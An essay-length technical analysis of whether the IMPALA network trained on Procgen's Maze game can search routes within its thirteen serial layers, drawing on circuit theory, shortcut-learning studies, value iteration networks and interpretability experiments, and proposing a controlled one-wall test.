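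Mix Barrington, Lu and colleagues (1997), in *Searching Constant Width Mazes Captures the AC0 Hierarchy*, use the same idea for mazes of a fixed width. They cut the maze into strips and combine the strips' summaries. They also count the possible summaries. Routes on a flat grid can't cross without meeting, which rules out many patterns. Four exits A, B, C and D, in order around a block, can form groups in 15 ways, and only one of these requires a crossing: A with C and B with D, in separate groups. That leaves 14. In general, $m$ exits allow at most

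$$C_m = \frac{1}{m+1}\binom{2m}{m}$$

patterns. These are the Catalan numbers, which also count the ways to arrange $m$ pairs of matching brackets.

A block with $w$ rooms on each side has $4w$ exits, which gives the following numbers (own arithmetic):

| Block | Exits | Patterns, at most | Yes/no values needed to tell them apart | Pairs of exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 rooms | 8 | 1,430 | 11 | 28 |
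| 4×4 rooms | 16 | 35,357,670 | 26 | 120 |
| 8×8 rooms | 32 | about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 56 | 496 |

The summaries are small enough to store in the cheese network's 128 channels. A 4×4 block takes 120 channels, one for each pair of exits. An 8×8 block would need a more compact code with at least 56 yes/no values, and that minimum is well below 128.

Merging is harder than storing because a route can pass back and forth between two blocks that share $w$ links up to $w$ times, so one merge may have to join $w+1$ stretches. With doubling, that takes $\log_2(w+1)$ rounds, rounded up. Building the full 13×13 grid from single rooms takes eight merges of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 rounds, 23 in total (own arithmetic). A one-ended search takes 336 rounds in the worst case, so merging needs far fewer, but more than thirteen.

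A lookup table takes fewer rounds but more units. A 2×2 block has four links inside it, so sixteen units, one for each pattern of open and closed links, could determine how its rooms connect in a single step. But a table for merging two 2×2 blocks in one step would need up to $1{,}430^2$ entries, or about two million, and one for two 4×4 blocks would need about $10^{15}$. A network could omit most of these entries if it handled only the common patterns, but it would then fail in unusual mazes.

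IMPALA's convolutions can cover the distances this method requires. Each unit of the network's last map corresponds to about 1.6 rooms in each direction, and the four convolutions on that map are just enough to bring information from all eight columns to the centre. If each merge took a single step, the whole maze could be merged there. Whether the method works therefore depends on how much of a merge one convolution with 128 channels can do, and nobody appears to have worked this out for mazes of this size.

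### What circuit theory proves

Mix Barrington and colleagues studied mazes using circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which a gate can take any number of inputs. They proved that for mazes $k$ rooms wide and of any length, $k$ alternating layers of AND and OR gates can decide whether a route exists, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length. They also proved that with fewer layers, the number of gates must grow faster than any polynomial.

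Their construction checks for walls that block a route instead of searching the corridors. In a maze one room wide, a route exists if every link between the two ends is open, which a single AND gate can check. In a wider maze, two rooms on the outer edge are connected unless an unbroken line of wall runs from edge to edge between them. Such a line is itself a path through a grid one room narrower, so checking for a route becomes checking that no such path exists in the narrower grid. Each of these steps takes one layer and reduces the width by one.

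For Procgen's 13×13 rooms, the construction takes thirteen layers and about 5,000 gates if the mouse and the cheese are both on the outer edge (own arithmetic). For a mouse in the bottom-left corner with two exits, the circuit can close one exit and check whether the mouse can still reach the cheese. IMPALA also happens to have thirteen serial steps, so the number of layers alone doesn't rule out an exact answer for mazes of this kind. But gates in this circuit read up to 576 results each, from all around the edge of the maze, which convolutions with 3×3 windows can't do.

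Theorems about what circuits cannot do don't settle the question either, because they describe how circuits must grow as mazes grow. For any single fixed size, a two-layer circuit can always list every case, although with 312 possible links the list could have up to $2^{312}$ entries.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for general graphs, any circuit of depth $d$ that finds paths of up to $k$ links among $n$ points needs at least $n^{\Omega(k^{1/(5d)}/d)}$ gates, where the Ω hides a constant factor. For 169 rooms, 168 links and thirteen layers, with the constant set to 1, the bound is about 1.5 gates (own arithmetic). The theorem is strong for large graphs, but at this size the bound is too small to constrain the network.

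Rectifier networks also differ from these circuits because they can add and compare numbers, which AND and OR gates can't do in a single layer. According to Allender and colleagues, the computer scientists Blum and Kozen showed that a computer can decide reachability in mazes of any width with very little memory. Allender and colleagues leave the exact difficulty of that problem open. The theorems also concern circuits that are right for every maze, while a trained network can score well and still fail on some.

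### What weights can do and what training finds

Training may never produce a method that a network is able to implement. Ringel and de Bem found this with a network that was capable of searching mazes perfectly but often learned to ignore part of its input. Ye and colleagues give the most precise explanation of why this happens.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict which points are linked by a path in random graphs of 20 points, and the networks got almost every new graph of the same kind right. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, even though the longest path in these is nine steps, the most that two layers can handle. The networks had learned to guess that two points are linked if both have many direct connections, which usually works in random graphs.

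According to their analysis, training at first strengthens both a calculation that follows paths and one that counts connections. Graphs with paths longer than the network can follow then strengthen the counting shortcut, since following paths gives no answer there. Graphs within its capacity weaken the shortcut whenever it joins points that have no path between them. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond capacity, the same two-layer transformer learned to solve the chains. In their simplified model, a small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm. Training only on graphs well below capacity also failed, because the networks didn't extend what they had learned to longer paths.

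Saparov and colleagues likewise had to design their training problems so that shortcuts didn't work. Even then, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They trained models from fourteen random starts for each graph size. When the graphs were fixed at 31 points, larger models didn't help. This is a reason to doubt that the cheese network's extra channels would lead it to a search that needs fewer layers, even though they give it room for one.

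Neither study is about convolutions, and both trained the networks on correct answers instead of rewards. If the same mechanism works in IMPALA, Procgen's usual mix of training levels is a poor one for learning to search. Mazes of 15×15 and above make up half the levels and most of the moves, and their routes are often too long for any of the local methods to follow in thirteen steps. The cheese is also always near the top-right corner, so heading up and right is a very good shortcut. This could be tested by training two IMPALA networks with randomly placed cheese, one on mazes up to 7×7 and one on all sizes, then running both on small mazes where the cheese lies just behind a wall and the direct way towards it is a dead end.

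## What experiments on trained networks show

IMPALA's thirteen serial steps limit what it can compute in one forward pass, but a trained network may do much less than that limit allows. Several groups have trained networks with different numbers of layers on mazes, and others have studied the cheese network itself.

### More layers help even when the whole maze is in range

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) separates the effect of a network's reach from that of its number of steps. Its networks receive a picture of a maze and output another that marks the shortest route. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. The mazes measured 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 squares, with 50,000 of each size for training and 10,000 for testing.

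The networks have 8 to 44 layers, all 3×3 convolutions without pooling, so every wall keeps its own unit. Eight convolutions are enough for every unit to cover a whole 9×9 maze, and twelve are enough for a 13×13 maze. Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers at all three maze sizes, so receptive field size was not the only limit. At any given depth, larger mazes were harder.

As a further check, the researchers spread out the nine positions of each convolution's window, which is known as dilation. This widens the receptive field without adding layers or weights. These networks solved more mazes, but they still improved with depth. The accuracies on 9×9 mazes were:

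| Network | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in each layer | 75.6% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| One block of weights, repeated | 75.1% | 90.4% | 94.7% | 95.2% |

The improvement most likely comes from the larger number of sequential steps, not from extra weights. Deeper networks usually have more of both, but the networks in the second row repeat the same four convolutions, so they add steps without adding weights. They did as well as the others.

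The table doesn't show which method the networks learned. A plain breadth-first search with eight rounds can't find a route longer than eight moves, and a route in a 9×9 maze can have up to 48. An eight-layer network marks the whole route correctly in three quarters of the mazes, so it probably uses a faster method, unless most of the routes are very short. Accuracy by path length would help settle this, but the study reports accuracy by maze size and depth instead.

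IMPALA has thirteen steps, close to the depth of the 12-layer networks, which solved about nine in ten small mazes. The comparison is rough because those networks kept full resolution and learned from correct routes, while IMPALA pools its feature maps and learns from reward. IMPALA's task is easier in one respect, since it only has to choose the next move.

### A network that mostly fills dead ends

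Knutson and colleagues tested a recurrent network trained only on 9×9 tree mazes. Running it for more rounds let it solve larger mazes, and with 3,000 rounds it solved all 100 test mazes at each tested size up to 99×99. A second network, which iterates until its internal state stops changing, was nearly perfect up to 59×59 but did worse on larger mazes.

The first network gave the same answer as dead-end filling in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some of them with loops. Agreement on tree mazes is weak evidence that the network had learned dead-end filling, because a tree maze has only one correct answer and every working method finds it. The mazes with loops are more informative, because dead-end filling wrongly leaves loops in its answer and the network did the same.

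The network stopped matching dead-end filling when Knutson and colleagues changed where the route starts. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When it could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and was lower the more neighbours the start had. Dead-end filling handles such starts correctly. The researchers conclude that the network learned the method only approximately, and suggest that such networks may learn the simplest procedure that fits their training mazes.

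Training new networks on mazes with even a very small share of loops greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes, but made the networks worse at solving mazes larger than those they had trained on. None of the new networks clearly followed a known algorithm.

These results show that a convolutional network can learn something close to a local, step-by-step maze algorithm. They are weaker evidence about IMPALA, which can't run for extra rounds. They also show that matching an algorithm on familiar mazes doesn't prove that a network uses it, so a test of the cheese network has to include cases where the candidate methods give different answers.

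### Success by path length in planning networks

The clearest measurements of success against path length come from value iteration networks. Each layer of such a network performs one round of a planning method that spreads the value of the goal outwards across the map:

$$V^{(n+1)}_{i,j} = \max_a \sum_{i',j'} T_{a,i',j'}\left(R_{i-i',\,j-j'} + V^{(n)}_{i-i',\,j-j'}\right).$$

Here $V^{(n)}$ is the map of values after $n$ layers, $R$ is a map of rewards that the network computes from the picture, and $T$ holds the weights for each action $a$. With 3×3 windows, the goal's value spreads outward one square per layer.

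In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested value iteration networks on 25×25 mazes. The success rate of a 30-layer network fell considerably as routes got longer, and standard networks solved fewer than 10% of mazes whose shortest route exceeded 120 moves. Adding layers alone did not fix this, because a 300-layer network was hard to train and did poorly. Skip connections between layers made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers.

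Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the standard design failed completely on 35×35 mazes when the route needed more than 60 moves. They blamed too few layers and the fixed weights $T$, which are the same whether a neighbouring square is wall or floor. Their network computes $T$ from the maze at every square. It also trains the intermediate layers directly, comparing layer $n$'s choice of move with the correct one only in mazes whose route has $n$ moves or fewer. It solved nearly all mazes up to 35×35. On 100×100 mazes, the best version, with 5,000 layers, handled routes of up to 1,800 moves.

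In these experiments a run counts as a success if the player reaches the goal within $m^2$ moves, where $m$ is the width of the maze (1,225 moves on a 35×35 map). A player can take wrong turns and still succeed, so the success rates don't measure how often a single forward pass gives the right move.

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) trained a recurrent solver on 30×30 mazes whose unique shortest path covers 100 to 140 squares. Training backpropagated through only the last part of the computation. Halving that part from 32 steps to 16 lowered accuracy for networks of every size, even though the total number of steps stayed the same. IMPALA doesn't have this problem because training backpropagates through all of its layers, but it has far fewer steps.

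Shallow networks may also rely on straight-line distance. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) compared networks with 4 and 64 layers that estimate how promising each position is for reaching a goal. In a maze with a wall between start and goal, the 4-layer network gave high values to positions a short straight-line distance from the goal, even those on the wrong side of the wall. The 64-layer network's values followed the corridor. This comparison used one maze layout, so the deeper network may have learned that layout during training instead of searching it.

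### Does the cheese network use path distance?

Mini and colleagues studied which way the cheese network goes at a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then removed mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239 runs. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a few distances whether the mouse gets the cheese.

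The mouse got it in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting success would be right that often. Three distances together raised the accuracy to 82.4%. Removing each distance in turn shows how much it contributes:

| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
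| Without path distance from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

Most of the gain comes from how close the cheese is to the corner where it was during training. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese carry much of the same information (their correlation is 0.886), and each adds less than one percentage point when the other is included. Each validation set contained about 1,050 mazes, so an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 points (own arithmetic), and these small differences are weak evidence on their own.

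In the three-distance model, a longer straight line to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to get it, even among mazes with the same path distance, the only distance that would matter to an ideal player. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that the cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close.

The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is mixed. Its weight is −0.516 in the three-distance model but +0.523 in a model with six distances. The paper reports that the sign never flipped in its checks, so one of the printed numbers may be a mistake. The paper also fits the model to thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, using about 550 mazes for each. Path distance had a negative weight in all thirteen, while straight-line distance had a negative weight in nine, no weight in three and a positive weight in one. An earlier write-up by Mini and colleagues, based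 on 10,000 mazes and four distances, also gives path distance the larger weight.

An effect of straight-line distance could have several causes. The influence of distant pixels may fade in the convolutions, as the estimates of the effective receptive field suggest. The network may have too few steps to follow long routes, and may use nearness instead. The statistical model may also be too simple. If the effect of path distance were steep up to about a dozen moves and flat beyond that, a linear model would fit it badly, and straight-line distance could account for part of the error (own argument).

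Mini and colleagues also show a pair of mazes in which both straight-line distances from the decision square are the same but the route to the cheese is much longer in one. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze, so the network's choice depends on the walls as well as on the position of the cheese. However, one pair can't show whether the network measures the route or reacts to a local feature, such as a corridor that first leads away from the cheese.

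These results all describe which target the mouse goes for. When it heads for the corner instead of the cheese, it hasn't failed to find a route. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that the mouse consistently reaches the corner region without getting stuck in dead ends. They also tested the same network on a few hand-made mazes, including one where the mouse could go up or left and left led closer to the corner. The network chose left with 96% probability, so it doesn't simply prefer up and right. As with the pair of mazes above, a single example doesn't show how far ahead the network can follow a corridor.

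### The cheese signal halfway through

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at how each of the 128 channels in one layer changed. They found eleven channels that follow the cheese's position. IMPALA has completed seven of its thirteen serial steps by that layer.

To check what these eleven channels carry, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze and left the rest of the network unchanged. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, whatever the layout of the walls.

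A related experiment gives better evidence about search. It used a "cheese vector", which is the difference between the layer's values with and without cheese when the mouse is at the start. Subtracting this vector from the layer's values during a game often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

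A breadth-first search from the cheese would leave marks along the corridors around it, and those corridors differ from maze to maze. A cheese vector from one maze would then remove the wrong marks in another (own argument). The vector does transfer, so the network has probably not computed much of the route from the cheese by this layer. It could still have searched a few squares around the cheese, because marks that close would overlap in many mazes. It could also have started a search from the mouse, which the cheese vector wouldn't reveal.

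If marks from the cheese begin to spread only after this layer, the two-ended search can cover 17 moves instead of 24. The mouse's marks could still spread for twelve steps, but the cheese's could spread for only five (own arithmetic, with one unit per square).

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse by setting a single value in one of these channels to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, even with the other channels unchanged. The later layers can therefore turn a target position into useful moves in the six serial steps that remain after that point. The walls may already be encoded in other channels, and the network gets a new picture after each move, so it never needs to plan the whole route at once.

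They measured steering with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route,

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of a route with $t$ moves. On 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Steering worked less well in larger mazes and for squares farther from the route to the corner.

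These averages allow many mistakes. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of making the correct move at each step of a 20-move route, it would complete the route without an error about once in 6,000 attempts (own arithmetic). It would still reach the end much more often than that, because it can step back and try again.

### One moved wall and the last convolution

The one-wall experiment described earlier identified a channel in the last convolutional layer whose total was high only when the route to the cheese went up. In further runs on 25×25 mazes with the cheese in its training region, the route to the cheese almost always went up when the total was above 30, and so did the mouse. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes with such high totals, but this usually didn't lead to the cheese. When the channel was set to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with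 the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%.

The channel therefore affects the move, and its value depends on how the walls connect. That fits a network that computes part of a route, but it would also fit one that responds to local wall patterns near the mouse. The researcher chose this channel because it differed strongly between the two mazes, and the experiment didn't vary how far the moved wall was from the mouse. Local patterns would be a less likely explanation if the wall was thirty squares away than if it was two.

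When the cheese is outside its training region, the channel often points to the corner instead, so in those cases its value can't be the result of a search for the cheese. It might come from a search for the corner, from learned cues, or from a mixture of signals that usually agree in training.

### Scores by network size

If the number of steps in a forward pass limits IMPALA on Maze, a deeper version should do better and a wider one should gain less. The published comparisons mostly vary width. Cobbe and colleagues tested wider versions of IMPALA and a much smaller network with three convolutional layers, which almost completely failed to train. The smaller network differs from IMPALA in several ways besides depth, so its failure doesn't show the effect of depth alone. The Maze results appear only as learning curves that combine all maze sizes.

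Trumpp and colleagues also added a fourth block to IMPALA on ten of the sixteen games. The block adds four serial steps, but on 4×4 maps, where each unit corresponds to more than six maze squares in each direction (own arithmetic). It is therefore a poor test of whether more steps would allow a longer search. Adding layers on the 32×32 maps, where each square still has its own unit, would be a better test.

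Average scores on Maze wouldn't settle the question, even if tables of them existed. A network that solved every maze except those of the largest size would still average about 9.2 points out of 10 (own arithmetic). The blind policy scores 4 points, which narrows the useful range of scores further. No one appears to have published IMPALA's success on Procgen mazes by path length, so the main prediction of the step-by-step argument remains untested.

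### A test with one wall at a known distance

A better experiment would move a wall at a chosen distance from the mouse and check whether the next move changes as it should.

One way to do this without creating a loop is to put the cheese in a dead-end room, which has a single opening, here called its door. Closing the door and opening a wall on another side of the room connects the cheese to a different neighbour. The result is always a tree, because the rest of the maze is connected without loops and the room still hangs from it by a single link (own argument). The procedure would be:

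1. Generate many 25×25 mazes with Procgen's own algorithm. For each dead-end room, list the neighbouring rooms behind its closed sides.
2. For each possible new door, find the routes from the mouse's usual start to the cheese through the old door and through the new one. Keep the pair if the two routes part at a fork before either door, and place the mouse on that fork.
3. Draw both versions with the game's software, with the mouse and cheese in the same places, and run the network once on each picture.
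4. Add up the probabilities of outputs that have the same effect. Trim and Grayston count five distinct actions among the fifteen outputs, seven of which do nothing. The yellow-line study counts eleven that do nothing, so it's best to try each output once in the game.
5. Count the pair as correct only if the most probable move enters the right branch in both versions.
6. Plot the share of correct pairs against the path length from the fork to the cheese, with at least 1,000 pairs at each length or range of lengths.

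The two versions usually have routes of different lengths. The plot should use the shorter length, because a network that can detect only the shorter connection, and otherwise takes the other branch, gets both versions right. Pairs with two long routes will be rare, since neighbouring rooms usually connect through a short detour, so finding them requires searching many mazes.

Scoring mazes in pairs makes the result easier to interpret, because a network that ignores the door scores zero. It makes the same move in both versions of the maze, so it gets only one of them right. If each maze were scored separately, the network would score 50%.

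The design also prevents dead-end filling from solving long cases cheaply. When the route runs through one branch, the other branch still extends to the room next to the cheese. The network would have to fill nearly the whole length of that branch to rule it out (own argument). The remaining step-by-step methods have the budgets worked out earlier. A 3×3 window can take a corner in one step, so the plot should also show each route's length minus its number of bends, which is the number of steps a search would need:

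| Where correct pairs disappear, in search steps | Explanation that would fit |
|---|---|
| About 3 | One-ended search that stops when walls lose their own units |
| Just under 10 | One-ended search that switches to whole rooms on the 16×16 maps |
| 13 | One-ended search with one unit per square throughout |
| 17 to 20 | Two-ended search on the real maps, or one whose cheese marks start halfway through |
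| 24 | Two-ended search with one unit per square throughout |
| No clear limit | A method that joins stretches of route, or a cue that the controls missed |

The boundaries will not be this sharp in practice, and a limit at 13 could be a coincidence. Changing the network would give stronger evidence. An extra residual block on the 32×32 maps adds two serial steps, so it should move the limit by about two steps for a one-ended search and four for a two-ended search. Doubling the channels shouldn't move the limit, unless the network uses channels to search faster (own argument).

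The network trained with randomly placed cheese is the better one to test, because it had to find cheese anywhere in the maze. The same test works on the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, as long as the cheese is in that region. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may fail to follow the door only because it is heading for the corner.

### Controls

The most serious shortcut in this test is to choose the first move from the door's side of the cheese. In the 5×5 maze at the start, opening the wall above the cheese makes "up" the correct move at the fork, and opening the wall below makes it "down". A network could learn that a door above the cheese usually means going up, without following the corridor. The test therefore needs equal numbers of pairs where the door's side matches the correct first move and pairs where it doesn't. A network that relies on the door's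 side would get the matching pairs right and swap the two moves in the others.

If a change to the picture merely disturbs the network, it should produce as many swapped pairs as correct ones. The plot should show both counts, because only the difference between them is evidence that the network follows the route. Another check is to move the door of a different dead-end room, one without cheese. The correct move stays the same, so any change in the network's choice is a side effect.

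Path length and straight-line distance were strongly correlated in the mazes that Mini and colleagues studied, so a test also needs to separate them. Each path length should include pairs with the cheese close in a straight line and pairs with it far away. If success falls with straight-line distance at a fixed path length, the cause is more likely to be that influence fades within the receptive field than that the network has too few steps.

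A route's shape may matter beyond its number of bends. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute their Sokoban network's choice of the longer plan to its straight stretches, which carried a stronger signal to the target. In a maze, a longer straight corridor might carry a stronger signal than a shorter winding one, even though a plain search needs more steps to cover it.

The fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so the network may treat a fork near the start differently from one in the middle. Reflecting each maze across the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner keeps both corners in place and swaps up with right. Testing on both the original and reflected mazes shows whether a result depends on a preference for up or right.

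The procedure also needs testing. A program that runs breadth-first search from the cheese and stops after thirteen rounds should produce a sharp drop after thirteen moves. An untrained network should give as many correct pairs as swapped ones. If either check fails, the test is building or scoring the pairs incorrectly.

### How the plot could mislead

A search method with a sharp limit could still produce a gradual decline in accuracy at longer distances, because the plot averages over routes of 20 moves that have many bends and others that have few. Mixing maze sizes has the same effect. Plotting each maze size separately, for routes with similar numbers of bends, would show whether the decline is really gradual.

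Success at 30 or 40 steps would rule out the plain searches, but it wouldn't show that the network traces routes exactly. The network might instead have learned statistical regularities of Kruskal mazes that predict which branch leads to a given room. Testing it on mazes from another generator, such as Wilson's, would help distinguish the two explanations. Failure there would suggest learned regularities, although a change of generator can also impair a network that does search.

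Failure at a long distance also has more than one explanation. The network may have enough steps but not have learned to use them, as happened in many of Ringel and de Bem's training runs. A limit far below the calculated budget therefore describes that particular trained network. Training several networks from different starting weights would show how much the limit varies.

Single moves are a better test of what the network can do in one forward pass than complete games. The mouse gets a new picture after every move, so in a complete game it can enter a wrong branch, turn round and choose again. If it walks 28 squares into a wrong branch before turning back, the detour takes 56 moves. On a 48-move route it could make eight such detours and still reach the cheese within the 500-move limit (own arithmetic). The network could therefore have a high success rate even if it chose poorly at every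 distant fork.

Recovering from a wrong turn depends on chance, because the network has no memory. If the mouse always made the most probable move, it would take the same wrong branch each time it returned to a fork, because the network's input would be the same. In normal games the mouse samples its moves from the network's probabilities, so it eventually tries something else. The main plot should therefore use only the first move from each fork. A second plot could count the extra moves in complete games, to show how much of the success comes from turning back.
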